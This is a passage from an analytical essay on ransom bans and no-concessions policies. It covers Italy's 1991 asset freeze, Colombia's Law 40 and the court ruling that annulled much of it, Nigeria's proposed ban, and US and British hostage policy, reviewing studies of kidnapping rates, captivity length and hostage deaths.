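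Still, the drug trade can't explain everything. Barbieri and Mete point out that some of the remaining kidnapping gangs were not moving into it. Kidnapping could even help traffickers by drawing the police away from their shipments.

Better policing ended some kidnappings. According to the commission's report, gangs of travelling fairground workers kidnapped people, mainly in the north, between 1975 and 1983, until the capture and conviction of their leaders stopped them. By the late 1980s investigators had better ways to identify kidnappers when they made contact, and the United States was offering the use of its satellites. A few families in the Locride had also taken over kidnapping in Calabria, which made the kidnappers more efficient but easier to investigate.

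The government had already tried to strengthen enforcement. Fanfani, Scalfaro and Rognoni (1987), in *Conversione in legge del decreto-legge 10 luglio 1987, n. 272*, asked Parliament to confirm an emergency decree on kidnapping that would give the police and magistrates more power. At Luino, in Lombardy, security forces later killed all four members of a gang before they could carry out a planned kidnapping. Parliament also denied imprisoned kidnappers privileges, such as those introduced under an earlier reform, unless they cooperated with investigators.

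Barbieri and Mete think electoral pressure made the state tougher. During Casella's captivity, 42 Calabrian mayors resigned in protest at the government's failure against the mafia, and the Communist opposition attacked the ruling coalition. The Christian Democrats, the coalition's main party, also faced a new competitor in the Northern League, which accused the central government of corruption. In January 1990 the Christian Democrat leader, Arnaldo Forlani, called for the death penalty for kidnappers who killed.

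This explanation has the same timing problem as the freeze, because publicity was greatest between 1988 and 1990, when kidnapping was already far below its peak. Electoral pressure could help explain why the last gangs stopped, which is Barbieri and Mete's main question, but not the larger fall before that. Their evidence for it comes from newspaper and television coverage and the Casella case, and is stronger for the claim that politicians felt pressure than for the claim that this pressure affected kidnappers.

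### Ransoms after 1991

Barbieri and Mete consider it highly likely that ransom payments continued after the law. They report more evidence of payments in the 1990s than before, and suggest that the use of covert state funds may have become harder to hide from the press. That would explain why more payments came to light even if fewer were made. If the state was paying, kidnappers could still hope for money when the family had none.

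In 1998 a speaker in the Camera dei deputati, Italy's lower house, accused the state of freezing families' assets while making secret deals with criminals. He named the kidnappings of Giuseppe Soffiantini, Silvia Melis and Alessandra Sgarella. This was a political attack, and he may not have had proof, but even an unproven accusation could still give kidnappers hope of a similar deal.

Families found ways around the freeze. Carboni and colleagues wrote that some refused to cooperate with magistrates, negotiated through third parties who were sometimes in league with the kidnappers, or tried to raise the money from criminals. In 1992 a judge in Reggio Calabria suspected that a freed hostage had promised to pay after his release, when the freeze would end. The judge asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the rule ending the freeze on release. The court refused because a judge could still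 order an ordinary seizure after the release if the usual conditions were met.

Some politicians wanted to weaken or repeal the law. In *Modifica alle misure in materia di sequestri di persona*, Campus, Caruso and colleagues (1996) cited Sardinia's former anti-mafia prosecutor, who had called the freeze absurd, uncivil and discriminatory. Martelli (1997) proposed repealing the freeze in *Abrogazione dell’articolo 1 del decreto-legge 15 gennaio 1991, n. 8*, arguing that its only effect had been to reduce hostages' chances of going free. Carboni and colleagues instead proposed letting a judge authorise a ransom when the family cooperated with investigators, and making such ransoms tax-deductible.

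Detotto and colleagues report that a ransom was paid for 75% of the surviving Sardinian victims between 1960 and 2010. They don't give separate figures for the years before and after the law, so their data don't show whether it made payment less common.

### How long victims were held

Martelli blamed the freeze for longer captivity. Carboni and colleagues did too, although they believed it had reduced the number of kidnappings. Detotto and colleagues came closer to the opposite conclusion. They modelled a kidnapper who decides each day whether to take the family's current offer or hold out for a better one. The offer rises as the family sells property and grows more desperate. But guarding a hostage is costly, and the kidnapper may lose the ransom if the police find him or the hostage escapes or dies.

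Suppose a family can offer 50 at first and 2 more each day. Guarding the hostage costs the kidnapper 0.5 a day, and each day brings a 1% risk of losing the ransom. Before counting that risk, he gains about 1.5 by waiting another day, so he holds out until 1% of the offer exceeds 1.5. This happens when the offer reaches about 150, after 50 days.

If a freeze stops the family from selling property, its offer might rise by only 1 a day. Waiting is then worth about 0.5 a day, and the kidnapper takes the 50 at once. If the freeze instead reduces the first offer to 10, while friends' contributions still add 2 a day, he waits about 70 days. So a freeze can shorten captivity by limiting what the family can raise later, or lengthen it by limiting what the family can raise immediately. Detotto and colleagues expected the freeze to shorten captivity, since a family might pay before the authorities act.

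They tested this on 134 victims kidnapped in Sardinia, whose captivity lasted between 1 and 325 days and averaged 57. In their main analysis, the chance of captivity ending on any given day was 11% higher after the freeze became compulsory. That difference was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect, partly because only about 17 of the kidnappings came after the change. They also date the compulsory freeze to the end of 1991, although the decree was in force from early that year. With so few cases, even a small dating error could affect the estimate.

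The claim that the law shortened captivity rests on a further analysis that accounts for a long upward trend in its length. Compared with that trend, captivity after the law was about three times as likely to end on any given day, with a wide margin of error of roughly 1.2 to 8 times. The result also assumes that captivity would have kept getting longer at the same rate without the law. If it had stopped getting longer for other reasons, the estimate would overstate the freeze's effect.

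Sardinian kidnappings after 1991 were either short, lasting only a few days, or long, averaging about 200 days. Detotto and colleagues suggest that the freeze encouraged quick settlements in some cases and delayed payment in others. To test whether it encouraged quick settlements, they estimated the law's effect on the share of kidnappings that lasted four days or less. They mark the result as statistically significant, but the reported effect is 6 × 10⁻⁴⁸, with a standard error about 70 times larger, so it gives no real support to the idea.

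Detotto and colleagues also found that kidnappers held managers and business owners longer than freelance professionals such as doctors. They think this is because business wealth is harder to turn into cash. A freeze has the same effect on everybody's wealth, so it might lengthen captivity.

Barbieri and Mete found that 563 kidnappings across Italy, by gangs of all kinds, lasted an average of 49 days in the 1970s, 99 in the 1980s and 74 in the 1990s. They write that captivity grew longer while the law was being prepared and coming into force, perhaps because of the political response to kidnapping. The most striking increase came in the late 1980s, among Calabrian gangs operating outside Calabria. The compulsory freeze can't have caused an increase that began before it existed, although discretionary freezes like Calia's might have contributed.

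These simple averages also depend on the mix of short and long kidnappings. For example, eight kidnappings of 30 days and two of 300 days would average 84 days. Without six of the short ones, the average would rise to 165 days, although no victim would be held longer. The average could have risen this way in the 1980s as less professional gangs stopped kidnapping.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Both show that captivity was getting longer before the law. The national average length of captivity was lower in the 1990s than in the 1980s, which fits the claim that the law shortened captivity, but higher than in the 1970s, which fits the critics' claim that the law lengthened it. Detotto and colleagues reach their more favourable conclusion by comparing Sardinian cases with a projected trend, while Barbieri and Mete do not estimate what would have happened without the law.

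### Penalties and hostage deaths

The Sardinian study leaves out 28 deaths because there is no way to know how long the kidnappers would otherwise have held those victims. If a freeze led kidnappers to kill some hostages they would otherwise have held for months, those long captivities would be missing from the data and the average captivity would look shorter.

In a record published by Italy's Chamber of Deputies, a lawyer named Piras compares the hostage to a banker's draft, which has value only while the holder can cash it. Once the ransom arrives, the kidnapper gains no more money by keeping the hostage alive.

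Marginal deterrence matters most at this point. Suppose the police catch 40% of kidnappers who release their hostage and 30% of those who kill, and the sentence is 15 years for kidnapping and 30 for killing the hostage. A kidnapper who has the ransom can expect an average of 6 years in prison if he releases the hostage and 9 if he kills, so he has a reason to release. If Parliament raises the sentence for kidnapping to 25 years, he can expect 10 years if he releases the hostage and still only 9 if he kills. If it also raises the sentence for killing to 40 years, he can expect 12 years if he kills, so he again has a reason to release.

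Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2015), in *Evidence of marginal deterrence*, found this pattern in Italian kidnappings between 1960 and 2012. Hostage deaths became more common after lawmakers raised the penalty for kidnapping, which brought it closer to the penalty for killing. The trend reversed after they raised the penalty for killing as well. Two shifts that each followed a change in the law are less likely to be a coincidence than one, though other things in Italy were changing too.

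The pattern is less clear in Barbieri and Mete's data. Of the 654 victims, 79 (about 12%) died. Barbieri and Mete saw no marked change in the death rate apart from a brief rise in 1989, but most years had only a few deaths, so a moderate effect could be hard to see on a yearly chart.

Neither study measures whether the freeze itself led to more deaths. But the gap between the penalties matters more when a freeze keeps ransoms small. Carboni and colleagues' bill proposed 30 years for kidnapping, life imprisonment if the hostage died, and 21 years for an accomplice who broke with the gang and enabled the hostage to go free unharmed. Even after months of captivity, a gang member could have received a shorter sentence by releasing the hostage.

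### What the Italian data can identify

The national figures show that the 1991 law did not cause most of the decline in kidnapping, but they don't show whether it made kidnapping end sooner. The freeze applied nationwide, so there is no region without it to use as a comparison, and the same decree introduced the police units and protection for informers.

None of these studies compares Sardinia, Calabria and the north to estimate the effect of the law. Detotto and colleagues used only Sardinian cases to study the length of captivity, and their work on hostage deaths concerns penalties across Italy. Barbieri and Mete describe differences between regions and gangs but don't use them to test the effect of the freeze.

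Comparing districts where magistrates froze assets at different rates before 1991 could provide a better test. If magistrates in one district had already frozen assets in nine cases out of ten and those in another had done so in only one in ten, the law changed practice much more in the second district. If freezes deter kidnapping, it should have fallen further there. Researchers would have to check that gangs had not moved between districts, as Calabrian gangs easily could.

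The Interior Ministry data that Barbieri and Mete describe don't show whether a magistrate froze the family's assets, so someone would have to find that in the case files. Even then, with only about ten kidnappings a year nationwide, most districts would have too few cases for a reliable comparison.

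## Making payment a crime: Colombia and Nigeria

Italy blocked a family's money but did not punish close relatives who paid anyway. Colombia went further in January 1993, restricting relatives' property and making it a crime to arrange a ransom. Its Constitutional Court annulled or weakened most of those rules ten months later. Families could then legally pay ransoms, both while Colombian kidnapping rose to its peak and while it fell to almost nothing.

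### What Law 40 prohibited

After more than a million Colombians signed a petition for a law against kidnapping, the Congreso de Colombia's *Ley 40 de 1993* (1993) took effect on 20 January. Article 12 set a prison term of one to two years for anyone who helped negotiate a ransom or insure against one. Under Article 7, anyone who took part in a transaction knowing that the money would pay a ransom, such as a neighbour who bought the family's car, faced one to five years.

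Article 18 resembled Italy's asset freeze but covered far more people. When prosecutors learned of a kidnapping, they had to list the property of the victim, the victim's spouse or partner, and relatives as distant as aunts and nephews. These people could use their property and run their businesses, but needed permission for any sale or mortgage that wasn't part of their ordinary business. Prosecutors could extend the controls to friends and companies whose money seemed likely to go towards the ransom. They could also agree to exempt a family that reported the kidnapping and cooperated.

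Banks had to report unusual withdrawals by these relatives, and prosecutors then had ten days to decide whether to allow them. A bank that knowingly released a large sum, or lent money for a ransom, risked a fine of 500 to 2,000 times the monthly minimum wage, and it had no right to recover such a loan. Article 19 barred anyone who handed over a ransom from suing to recover it.

Under Article 25, the government could cancel a company's state contracts if a manager hid or helped with a ransom payment for an employee. It had to expel a foreign subcontractor that did the same. Contractors who paid extortionists faced these penalties too, even if nobody had been kidnapped. Other articles voided ransom insurance and barred officials from public office for ten years if they helped with a payment. Anyone who knew directly of a kidnapping and didn't report it faced six months to a year in prison.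 Unlike Italy's law, this one didn't exempt relatives from the duty to report.

The law also raised the sentence for kidnapping for ransom to between 25 and 40 years, with another 8 to 20 years in aggravated cases, such as when the captivity lasted more than 15 days. A kidnapper who had held someone for three weeks faced up to 60 years, the new maximum for any crime. Killing the hostage could not raise that maximum, and it raised the minimum only from 33 years to 40, the minimum for aggravated murder, so the law added little to deter kidnappers from killing a hostage they had held that long. It did encourage early release, because freeing a hostage within 15 days without getting anything could halve the sentence.

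### The necessity defence

A citizen, Alberto Zuleta Londoño, challenged the rules on payment, and the Corte Constitucional ruled on them on 24 November 1993. Its judgment, *Sentencia No. C-542/93* (1993), relied on the necessity defence, which already existed in Colombian criminal law. This defence excuses an otherwise criminal act committed to protect one's own or another person's rights from a present or imminent danger. The person must have had no other way to avoid the danger, must not have caused it deliberately or recklessly, and must have no legal duty to face it.

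The judges found that people who pay ransoms usually meet all these conditions. A hostage may die at any moment, and the authorities generally fail to free hostages. The family did nothing to cause the danger. Unlike soldiers and police officers, civilians have no duty to risk their lives.

Congress could normally narrow a defence it had created, but the court held that it could not narrow this one because the defence protected constitutional rights to life and liberty. Citing Kant, the judges added that the state may not use a person as a means to other people's ends without that person's consent. They wrote that the public interest could override property rights but not a hostage's life.

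The court thought a ban on ransoms would be unconstitutional even if Congress attached no criminal penalties. It also thought such a ban would be absurd, like forbidding people to die or fall ill. Someone who pays under threat has not freely consented to the payment.

The judges called the argument that ransoms finance further kidnappings a half-truth. They reasoned that the hostage was already in danger, while others would be harmed only if the authorities failed to stop the kidnappers. This is the weakest part of the ruling, because if a ransom makes another kidnapping likely, the next victim matters just as much, even though nobody yet knows who it will be. But the court's main argument didn't depend on this claim, so better evidence that bans deter kidnapping would probably not have changed its decision.

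One citizen who defended the law, Vicente Emilio Gaviria, proposed a compromise. Families have a legal duty to report a kidnapping, so he thought they should be able to claim necessity only if they had gone to the authorities and tried every lawful option. That rule would give families who wanted to pay a reason to involve the police, but they wouldn't know how long they had to wait before paying.

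Judge Vladimiro Naranjo Mesa dissented in part. He argued that paying a ransom immediately gives kidnappers what they want but may not free the hostage, since some gangs took the money and then demanded more or killed the victim. He still accepted the necessity exception in Article 12. His main objection was that the court should have kept the controls on relatives' assets and on banks.

| Rule in Law 40 | After the ruling |
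|---|---|
| Prison for negotiating or mediating a ransom (Article 12) | In force, except for people acting out of necessity or with another legal justification |
| Penalties for officials and companies (16, 25) | In force, with the same exception |
| Control of relatives' assets (18) | Annulled |
| No legal action to recover a ransom (19) | Annulled |
| Controls on withdrawals and loans (20, 21, 24) | Annulled |
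| Ransom insurance void (26) | In force |

Colombia's general ban on payment had lasted 308 days. People who acted for profit, or to enrich the kidnappers, could still go to prison, and the longer sentences and the duty to report stayed in force. Zuleta had not challenged the clause in Article 7 under which the neighbour who bought the car could be punished, so it survived until the court struck it down in 1994, according to the notes in an official edition of *Ley 40*.

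### What happened in those ten months

The authorities seem to have rarely enforced the ban. In *El populismo punitivo en Colombia*, a master's thesis on the law, González Cifuentes (2025) reports three cases under Article 7 in 1993 and seven in 1994. That article also covered people who helped kidnappers escape, so some or all of these cases may not have involved ransoms. He found no statistics for the offences of failing to report a kidnapping.

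Supporters of the law said it was already working. Naranjo's dissent quotes a Defence Ministry report that counted 579 kidnappings in the first five months of 1993, 32% fewer than in the same months of 1992. The ministry said the fall began in October 1992, while Congress was considering the bill. It credited the law, the security forces, public support and a publicity campaign.

But the ministry's figures allow a closer comparison. It reported 1,320 kidnappings in 1992, including 244 in the last three months, which leaves 1,076 for the first nine.

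| Period | Kidnappings | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| January–May 1992 | 852 | 170 |
| June–September 1992 | 224 | 56 |
| October–December 1992 | 244 | 81 |
| January–May 1993 | 579 | 116 |

According to these figures, kidnapping had fallen steeply by mid-1992, before the bill reached the Senate, and was more frequent after the law took effect than just before. The ministry may have combined inconsistent counts, and kidnapping may vary with the time of year. Either way, the figures are not good evidence that the ban reduced kidnapping.

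The acting inspector general, Mauricio Echeverry Gutiérrez, doubted that kidnappings had really fallen. He told the court that the law had frightened hostages' relatives more than it had frightened kidnappers, and that more families seemed to be hiding kidnappings from the authorities. He gave no figures for unreported cases, so the size of this effect is unknown. He credited any success to the armed forces and the special anti-kidnapping units, known as UNASE.

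*Kidnapping in Colombia*, a research summary from the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation, describes a statistical analysis of kidnapping figures over time. The analysis did not confirm the common belief that the anti-kidnapping law had caused the first drop in Colombian kidnapping. Because the ban lasted only ten months, the analysis could have missed a small effect.

### The rise after the ban

Colombia had about 1,400 kidnappings in 1994, the first full year after the ruling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Colombia Aims to Ransom Nation From Kidnapers’ Grip*. *Kidnapping and extortion*, an overview from the English-language news site Colombia Reports, gives about 3,600 victims in 2000 and at least 174 in 2018.

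| Year | Recorded kidnappings | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 259 | Defence Ministry |
| 1988 | 709 | Defence Ministry |
| 1991 | 1,717 | Defence Ministry |
| 1992 | 1,320 | Defence Ministry |
| 1994 | about 1,400 | Los Angeles Times |
| 2000 | about 3,600 | Colombia Reports |
| 2018 | at least 174 | Colombia Reports |

These sources may count kidnappings differently, so the small difference between 1992 and 1994 means little. But kidnappings more than doubled between 1994 and 2000, then fell by about 95% by 2018, and those changes are much too large to be explained by differences in counting.

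González Cifuentes judges Law 40 by comparing police figures from before and after 1993. Because kidnapping soared, he concludes that the law failed to eradicate the crime or greatly reduce it. That is a fair verdict on the longer sentences, which stayed in force, but not on the payment ban, because the comparison treats the whole law as being in force after 1993, although he describes the ruling that annulled much of it. He also does not estimate how many kidnappings there would have been without the law.

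He has a good explanation for why the longer sentences did so little. In another 1993 ruling, which upheld those sentences, the same court said that the authorities investigated 57.3% of known kidnappings and that 10.62% of those investigations ended in conviction, so about 6% of known kidnappings led to a conviction. If each conviction had brought the new minimum of 25 years, the expected sentence would have been about a year and a half per known kidnapping. Several senators had warned of this problem in the debate and voted for the law anyway.

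### Kidnapping to enforce a tax

The payment ban might not have worked well even if the court had upheld it, because Colombia's guerrillas had another reason to kidnap. For *The Logic of Kidnapping in Civil War*, Gilbert (2022) interviewed soldiers, security officials and former members of armed groups, including the FARC and the ELN, the two main guerrilla armies. The groups' main source of money was protection rackets, in which they demanded regular payments, which they called taxes, from people in areas where they operated. Gilbert concludes that the groups kidnapped people who didn't pay, both to punish them in the most lucrative way and to deter others from refusing.

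Suppose a group taxes 50 ranchers 10 each a year, and one refuses to pay. If the group does nothing, ten others will stop paying next year, and it will lose 100. Kidnapping the rancher who refused costs 30 in guards and risk. The group gains from the kidnapping even if his family pays nothing, because his neighbours keep paying. In the earlier formula, this gain is part of V.

A ransom ban can't deter a group in this position. It might even lead the group to kill the rancher instead, since that would also frighten his neighbours and the group wouldn't have to hold him. To remove the motive, the state would have to stop the taxes. Article 25 was meant to do this for government contractors, but most ranchers were not contractors.

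Ranchers were frequent victims. The head of their national association told the Los Angeles Times that guerrillas had abducted 400 of them in the first part of 1995 and killed 42. This fits Gilbert's account, because a rancher can't easily move his land out of a guerrilla group's reach. But ranchers also had property to sell, so kidnappers who cared only about ransoms would have targeted them too. Ransoms did matter to the guerrillas, who got about half their income from abductions, according to the same article.

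In *A Protection Model of Kidnapping*, the economist Anja Shortland similarly asks why mafias abduct anyone when they usually live on protection money. The paper studies more than 35,000 Colombian kidnappings by municipality from 1993 to 2010. If a threat to kidnap works, most people pay and the group rarely has to carry it out. A low number of kidnappings may therefore mean that a place is safe, or that an armed group controls it so completely that nobody dares to refuse to pay.

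### Why kidnapping fell

Colombia expanded its specialised police work after the ban ended. In 1995 the government proposed special intelligence units, rewards for informants and much shorter sentences for kidnappers who helped to free their hostages. The official in charge, Alberto Villamizar, whose wife had been a hostage, said that the hostage's life came first. In 1996 Congress replaced UNASE with new units called GAULA. Kidnapping continued to rise for several years, so the units alone can't explain the later fall, though they may have needed time and more soldiers to become effective.

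The army's offensive against the guerrillas from 2002 fits the timing better. So does the demobilisation of the right-wing paramilitary groups, most of which disarmed between 2003 and 2006. The FARC disarmed too late to explain most of the fall, since it signed its peace agreement with the government in 2016 and Shortland places the end of the kidnapping boom in 2010. Its disarmament could help explain why kidnapping stayed low afterwards.

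Changes in the groups' finances probably mattered too, but they are hard to separate from military pressure. A group that loses control of a district can no longer tax it, so it has less reason to kidnap people there as punishment. It also loses the safe places where it could hold hostages for months. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation summary found that the spread of armed groups was the main explanation for regional differences in kidnapping, while local conditions explained little. If the groups brought kidnapping to new regions, it could plausibly have ended there when they retreated.

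According to Colombia Reports, by 2018 small criminal gangs were doing most of the kidnapping, and the total had fallen back to its level before the guerrillas started kidnapping. No study described here measures how much each cause contributed to the fall. But the figures do show that a country can almost eliminate kidnapping for ransom without forbidding families to pay.

### Nigeria's clause

In April 2022 Nigeria's Senate passed a bill setting a prison sentence of at least 15 years for anyone who paid a ransom or helped to transfer one. To become law, the bill also needed the approval of the House of Representatives and the president's signature. The next month President Muhammadu Buhari signed a different anti-terrorism act, which replaced the older law that the Senate's bill would have amended. The ban probably never became law, though some news reports have since described it as in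 force. There is no well-known case of a Nigerian family facing prosecution for paying.

Families don't act as if paying a ransom could put them in prison for 15 years. In 2026, the Associated Press named Abba Bukar and reported how much his father had paid to ransom him. Other families ask strangers for ransom money on social media, where the police can read the appeals.

Kidnappings rose by two-thirds in SBM's latest count, so the Senate's vote had not brought kidnapping under control. But we can't judge from this rise whether a ban works, because Nigerians were paying ransoms openly throughout.

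The ransom figures show how hard a real ban would be to enforce. Apart from the eight large payments to armed groups, SBM recorded only about 0.8 billion naira in ransoms. That averages about 100,000 naira, or less than $100, for each person in the count, far below what Bukar's father paid. Either very few families paid, or SBM's researchers didn't hear about most of the small ransoms. Prosecutors would have even more trouble finding payments, because a ban would give families a reason to hide them.

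The eight large ransoms averaged almost 900 million naira. Few families could raise that much, so the money probably came from governments, companies or whole communities. A law aimed at parents would therefore not cover most of the recorded ransom money.

An unenforced ban can be worse than one a court has annulled. After the Colombian ruling, a family could pay and still ask the police for help without confessing to a crime. Where a ban remains law but is not enforced, kidnappers may collect as many ransoms as before, while cautious families avoid the police and lose any help the police could have given. Only an enforced ban could cut the payment rate, and neither country has tried one for long. Jenkins's judgement that ransom bans have had little effect therefore rests partly on bans that were never properly enforced.

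## Governments that refuse to bargain: the United States and Britain

Colombia's judges rejected a law that made families risk a relative's life to protect strangers. A no-concessions policy is less demanding for families because it binds only the government, which promises not to pay ransoms or free prisoners. The United States has made this promise since 1973, and Britain since the early 1970s. The United States has broken it at least once, and Britain may have broken it in the case that seemed to show the policy working.

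### How the American policy began

When Brazilian guerrillas seized the American ambassador in September 1969, U.S. officials argued that the host government had a duty to protect diplomats and should do whatever necessary to free him. Brazil released 15 prisoners in exchange. In later cases Guatemala, the Dominican Republic, Haiti and Mexico also freed prisoners to recover American diplomats, with tacit U.S. approval, according to Jenkins.

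Uruguay would not do the same. In 1970 the Tupamaros kidnapped Dan Mitrione, an American who advised the Uruguayan police, and demanded the release of 150 prisoners. Uruguay's government feared that freeing prisoners would provoke a military coup. American diplomats urged it to negotiate, and Washington considered paying a ransom disguised as a reward for information, although the usual account says both governments stood firm. Diplomatic cables published decades later indicate that Washington also pressed Uruguay to threaten to execute captured Tupamaros if Mitrione died. The Tupamaros killed Mitrione after ten days.

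Attitudes in Washington hardened as kidnappings and hijackings multiplied. In 1971 Turkish guerrillas demanded $400,000 for four American airmen. The United States told Turkey that it would neither pay nor press Turkey to pay. The kidnappers, fearing that the authorities were about to surround them, let the airmen go and fled.

In March 1973 members of the Palestinian group Black September took diplomats hostage in Khartoum, Sudan. They demanded the release of Palestinian prisoners held by Israel, members of a German terrorist group, and Sirhan Sirhan, who had killed Senator Robert Kennedy. President Nixon sent a senior diplomat to Khartoum to talk to them. But when a reporter asked him about Sirhan, Nixon said the government could not give in to blackmail: "we cannot do so and we will not do so." The hostage-takers heard his answer on the news and hours later killed the American ambassador,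 his deputy and a Belgian official.

Nixon was answering a question about one notorious prisoner, but his answer became the general policy before anyone had compared it with the alternatives. The group killed hostages soon after he refused, though it might have done so whatever he said.

Jenkins writes that American officials first wanted the no-concessions policy to stop host governments from leaving them to deal with the kidnappers. Only later did they defend it as a deterrent, and later still as a way to keep money from terrorists. Some also wanted to look tough. William Rogers, Nixon's secretary of state, slammed his fist into his palm as he called for a "masculine policy". When RAND's researchers found little evidence that refusing deterred anyone, they spoke frankly with Rogers's successor, Henry Kissinger, but the policy did not change.

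### What the United States still allows

In 2014 the Islamic State, the jihadist group then holding much of Syria and Iraq, murdered several American hostages. President Obama ordered a review of hostage policy that December, and the White House conceded in its *Fact Sheet US Government Hostage Policy* (2015) that the government had to treat hostages' families better. The review led to the White House's *Presidential Policy Directive/PPD-30* (2015).

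The directive kept the rule against government concessions and extended it to any person or group holding an American hostage, whether or not they are terrorists. Officials may still talk to hostage-takers. The directive also created a special envoy for hostage affairs, an official to keep families informed, and a team led by the FBI and other agencies to coordinate recoveries. American diplomats are supposed to persuade other governments to refuse concessions too.

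John Boehner, then Speaker of the House, objected that the changes could endanger more Americans. GantNews quoted him as saying that the United States had for over 200 years refused to pay ransom or negotiate with terrorists, but that is wrong. The early American government paid ransoms to the Barbary pirates of North Africa, before its wars with them and as part of a settlement afterwards. American officials had also talked to hostage-takers long before 2015.

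The US government discourages private ransoms but generally tolerates them. In its 2006 manual, the State Department strongly urged companies and citizens not to pay and told diplomats not to help plan a ransom, but it did not forbid payment. A separate law makes it a crime to give terrorists "material support", and officials warned at least two families of Islamic State hostages that they could face prosecution under it. In 2015, Obama announced that the government would not prosecute families for paying.

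His promise covered families, and Jenkins thinks people who help them may be at greater risk of prosecution. A mother can argue that she paid under duress, but a consultant who negotiates the ransom or carries the cash may not be able to. So even a family that is safe from prosecution could struggle to find anyone willing to deliver the money.

### Britain and the United Nations

Britain's refusal to make concessions also dates from the Tupamaros' kidnappings. The group seized the British ambassador to Uruguay in January 1971 and released him eight months later, though no government had freed any prisoners in exchange. Supporters of the policy counted his release as a victory.

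The Tupamaros said instead that they no longer needed a hostage because 106 of their comrades had just escaped from prison. In 2002 a British newspaper reported that the ambassador's release had followed secret talks and a payment of £42,000, arranged by President Salvador Allende of Chile. If that report is right, a ransom was paid in the case best known as a success for Britain's policy of refusing.

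British law is stricter than American practice on private ransom payments to terrorists. The Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to provide money that the giver knows, or has reasonable cause to suspect, may be used for terrorism, with no exception for ransoms. British families can still legally pay ransoms to ordinary criminals.

Britain also drafted UN Security Council Resolution 2133, which the Council adopted unanimously in January 2014. In it, the Council called on all states to prevent terrorists from benefiting from ransoms or political concessions and to secure the safe release of hostages. A government can't do both if paying is the only way to free a hostage. The resolution set no penalty for governments that pay, and secret payments are hard to prove.

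A more recent case in Mali suggests that the resolution does little to constrain a government that wants its citizens back. In October 2025, journalists citing unnamed sources reported that al-Qaeda's affiliate there had freed two Emirati hostages for about $50 million. That is two-fifths of the $125 million that European countries reportedly paid al-Qaeda and its affiliates between 2008 and 2014.

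The affiliate was already seizing more foreigners before the payment, including Indian workers at a cement factory in July 2025, so the ransom did not start the rise. Gunmen abducted five more Indian workers that November. The ransom may have encouraged this abduction, or the group may just have been continuing its attacks on foreign businesses.

### Why kidnappers may ignore the policy

Jenkins looked for an effect of the American policy in the University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database, which lists 356 Americans kidnapped between 1970 and 2016.

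| Period | Americans kidnapped | Where many of the kidnappings took place |
|---|---|---|
| 1970–79 | 78 | Latin America |
| 1980–89 | 66 | Lebanon |
| 1990–99 (no data for 1993) | 118 | Colombia |
| 2000–09 | 48 | Iraq and Afghanistan |
| 2010–16 | 46 | Syria and Iraq |

The data begin only three years before the policy, so they can't show whether kidnappings fell after 1973. The declared policy stayed the same for decades, so it can't explain why kidnappings rose in the 1990s or fell by more than half in the 2000s. Wars and insurgencies fit those changes better. This doesn't rule out a deterrent effect, because kidnappers might have taken more Americans if Washington had been willing to pay.

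Jenkins suggests that refusing to bargain may fail to deter kidnappers because they do not know about the policy, do not believe it, or do not care. Remote tribal groups and lone individuals, some of them mentally ill, probably did not know the policy, but they carried out only 18 of the 356 kidnappings (5%). Some members of larger groups may not have known it either.

Kidnappers in Lebanon had good reason to doubt that the United States would refuse to bargain. In the mid-1980s, Shia militants backed by Iran were holding several Americans there, including Father Martin Jenco, the local head of the charity Catholic Relief Services. His captors wanted the release of comrades imprisoned in Kuwait. They freed him after 18 months, even though they did not get it.

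The Reagan administration had been secretly selling weapons to Iran, which was supposed to use its influence over the militants in return. The captors released hostages one at a time as the weapons arrived, and seized others to replace them. Jenkins compares their remaining captives to a bank account. The news media exposed the deal in late 1986. The administration had also used profits from the sales to fund the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, after Congress had expressly forbidden it.

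The replacement kidnappings are what critics of concessions would predict. But militants and criminals had been kidnapping foreigners in Lebanon before the arms sales, so some of the later kidnappings might have happened without the sales. The sales more clearly damaged the policy's credibility, because they showed that kidnappers who had doubted Washington's public statements were right.

Denying that a ransom was paid may not convince anyone. In 2014 al-Qaeda's affiliate in Syria released the American journalist Peter Theo Curtis after holding him for 22 months. Qatar had negotiated his release, and Qatar, the United States and his family all denied that anyone had paid. But Qatar had reportedly helped to arrange ransoms for European hostages, so many people suspected a deal. Other kidnappers could have drawn the same conclusion even if no one had paid.

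The hijackers of an American airliner in 1985 could ignore American policy because they wanted concessions from Israel. They forced the plane to land in Lebanon, murdered a passenger, and demanded that Israel release more than 700 prisoners. The United States largely kept to its policy, conceding only a promise not to retaliate against Lebanon. The hijackers still got what they wanted from Israel, which released some of the prisoners during the crisis and 700 more after the last hostages were free, while denying any connection to the hijacking.

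Criminal gangs have no reason to care whether a government refuses to bargain if a family or employer can pay. The database doesn't identify the kidnappers in 118 of the 356 cases, and Jenkins thinks most of these were gangs looking for cash.

The policy also allows wartime prisoner exchanges. In 2014 the United States exchanged five Taliban leaders for an American soldier, Sergeant Bowe Bergdahl. Later that year the Islamic State murdered the journalist James Foley, for whom it had reportedly demanded $132 million and other concessions. In RAND's *Why the U.S. Swaps Prisoners but Doesn't Pay Ransom* (2014), Jenkins argued that the two decisions were consistent because Bergdahl was a soldier held by a wartime enemy, while Foley was a civilian held for ransom by terrorists. Armies have long exchanged prisoners, and an exchange gives the enemy no money.

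This is a reasonable legal distinction, but it does little for deterrence. A militant group may value five experienced commanders more than cash, and its members may not care which rules Washington applied. Jenkins later conceded that outsiders may see such distinctions as inconsistencies.

*Granting Concessions and Paying Ransoms to Terrorists* (Hyatt 2016), a thesis by a Louisiana police lieutenant, argues that a rule the government keeps breaking makes the country look weak. Hyatt recommends dropping the ban on concessions and concentrating on capturing or killing hostage-takers. He cites a 2014 Gallup poll in which 43% of Americans put the safe release of prisoners first, even if that meant compromising with terrorists, while 44% preferred to refuse negotiations to discourage future captures. A president who made a deal could therefore expect many voters to approve.

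Hyatt has weaker evidence that the policy fails to deter. He points out that hostage-taking has increased since 1970, but most hostages are not American, and the number of Americans taken might have grown faster without the policy. He also estimates that ransoms supplied only about 1% of the Islamic State's income, roughly $20.8 million out of $2 billion a year. But the Islamic State also had money from the cities and oilfields it held, whereas Jenkins reports that kidnapping became one of the main sources of income for al-Qaeda's affiliates in North Africa and Yemen.

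### Brazil, Uruguay and Argentina

The State Department asked RAND in 1972 how to deal with hostage-takers, and Jenkins and his colleagues studied cases in several countries. Their early results, summarised in 1975, showed little connection between a government's willingness to bargain and whether kidnappings continued.

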